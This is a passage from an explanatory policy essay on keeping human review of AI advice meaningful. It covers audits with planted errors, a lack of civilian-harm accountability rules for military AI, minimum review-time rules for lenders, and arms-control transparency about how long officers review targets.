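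Audits test whether a person would refuse when there is good reason to. They need to cover agreements as well as overrides, because an officer who approves everything leaves no overrides to examine. Planted errors help, and a rough test doesn't need many, because someone who normally misses three errors in ten has less than a 3% chance of catching all ten in a test of ten. Audits can also identify the people who deserve the veto, such as the few bail judges who outperformed the algorithm.

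Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

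Only rules that apply to every firm can address the losses a firm as a whole suffers when its rivals check AI advice less. A minimum review time, or a minimum score on tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors, would cost every lender about the same. Regulators could enforce either rule by inspecting reviewers' workloads and repeating the tests. A lender could still follow the advice nearly always, but it would no longer save money by making it impossible for reviewers to reject that advice.

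States have no regulator above them, so they must be able to check on one another. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty told a banned type of Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. AI has no equivalent that experts on all sides would accept, and a rival can't tell by satellite whether officers spend 20 minutes or 20 seconds on a target. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI treaties, and discuss confidence-building measures, in which states try to lower the risk of conflict by being more open with one another. Armies could begin by publishing how many people review each target and for how long, although their rivals would have to take the figures on trust.
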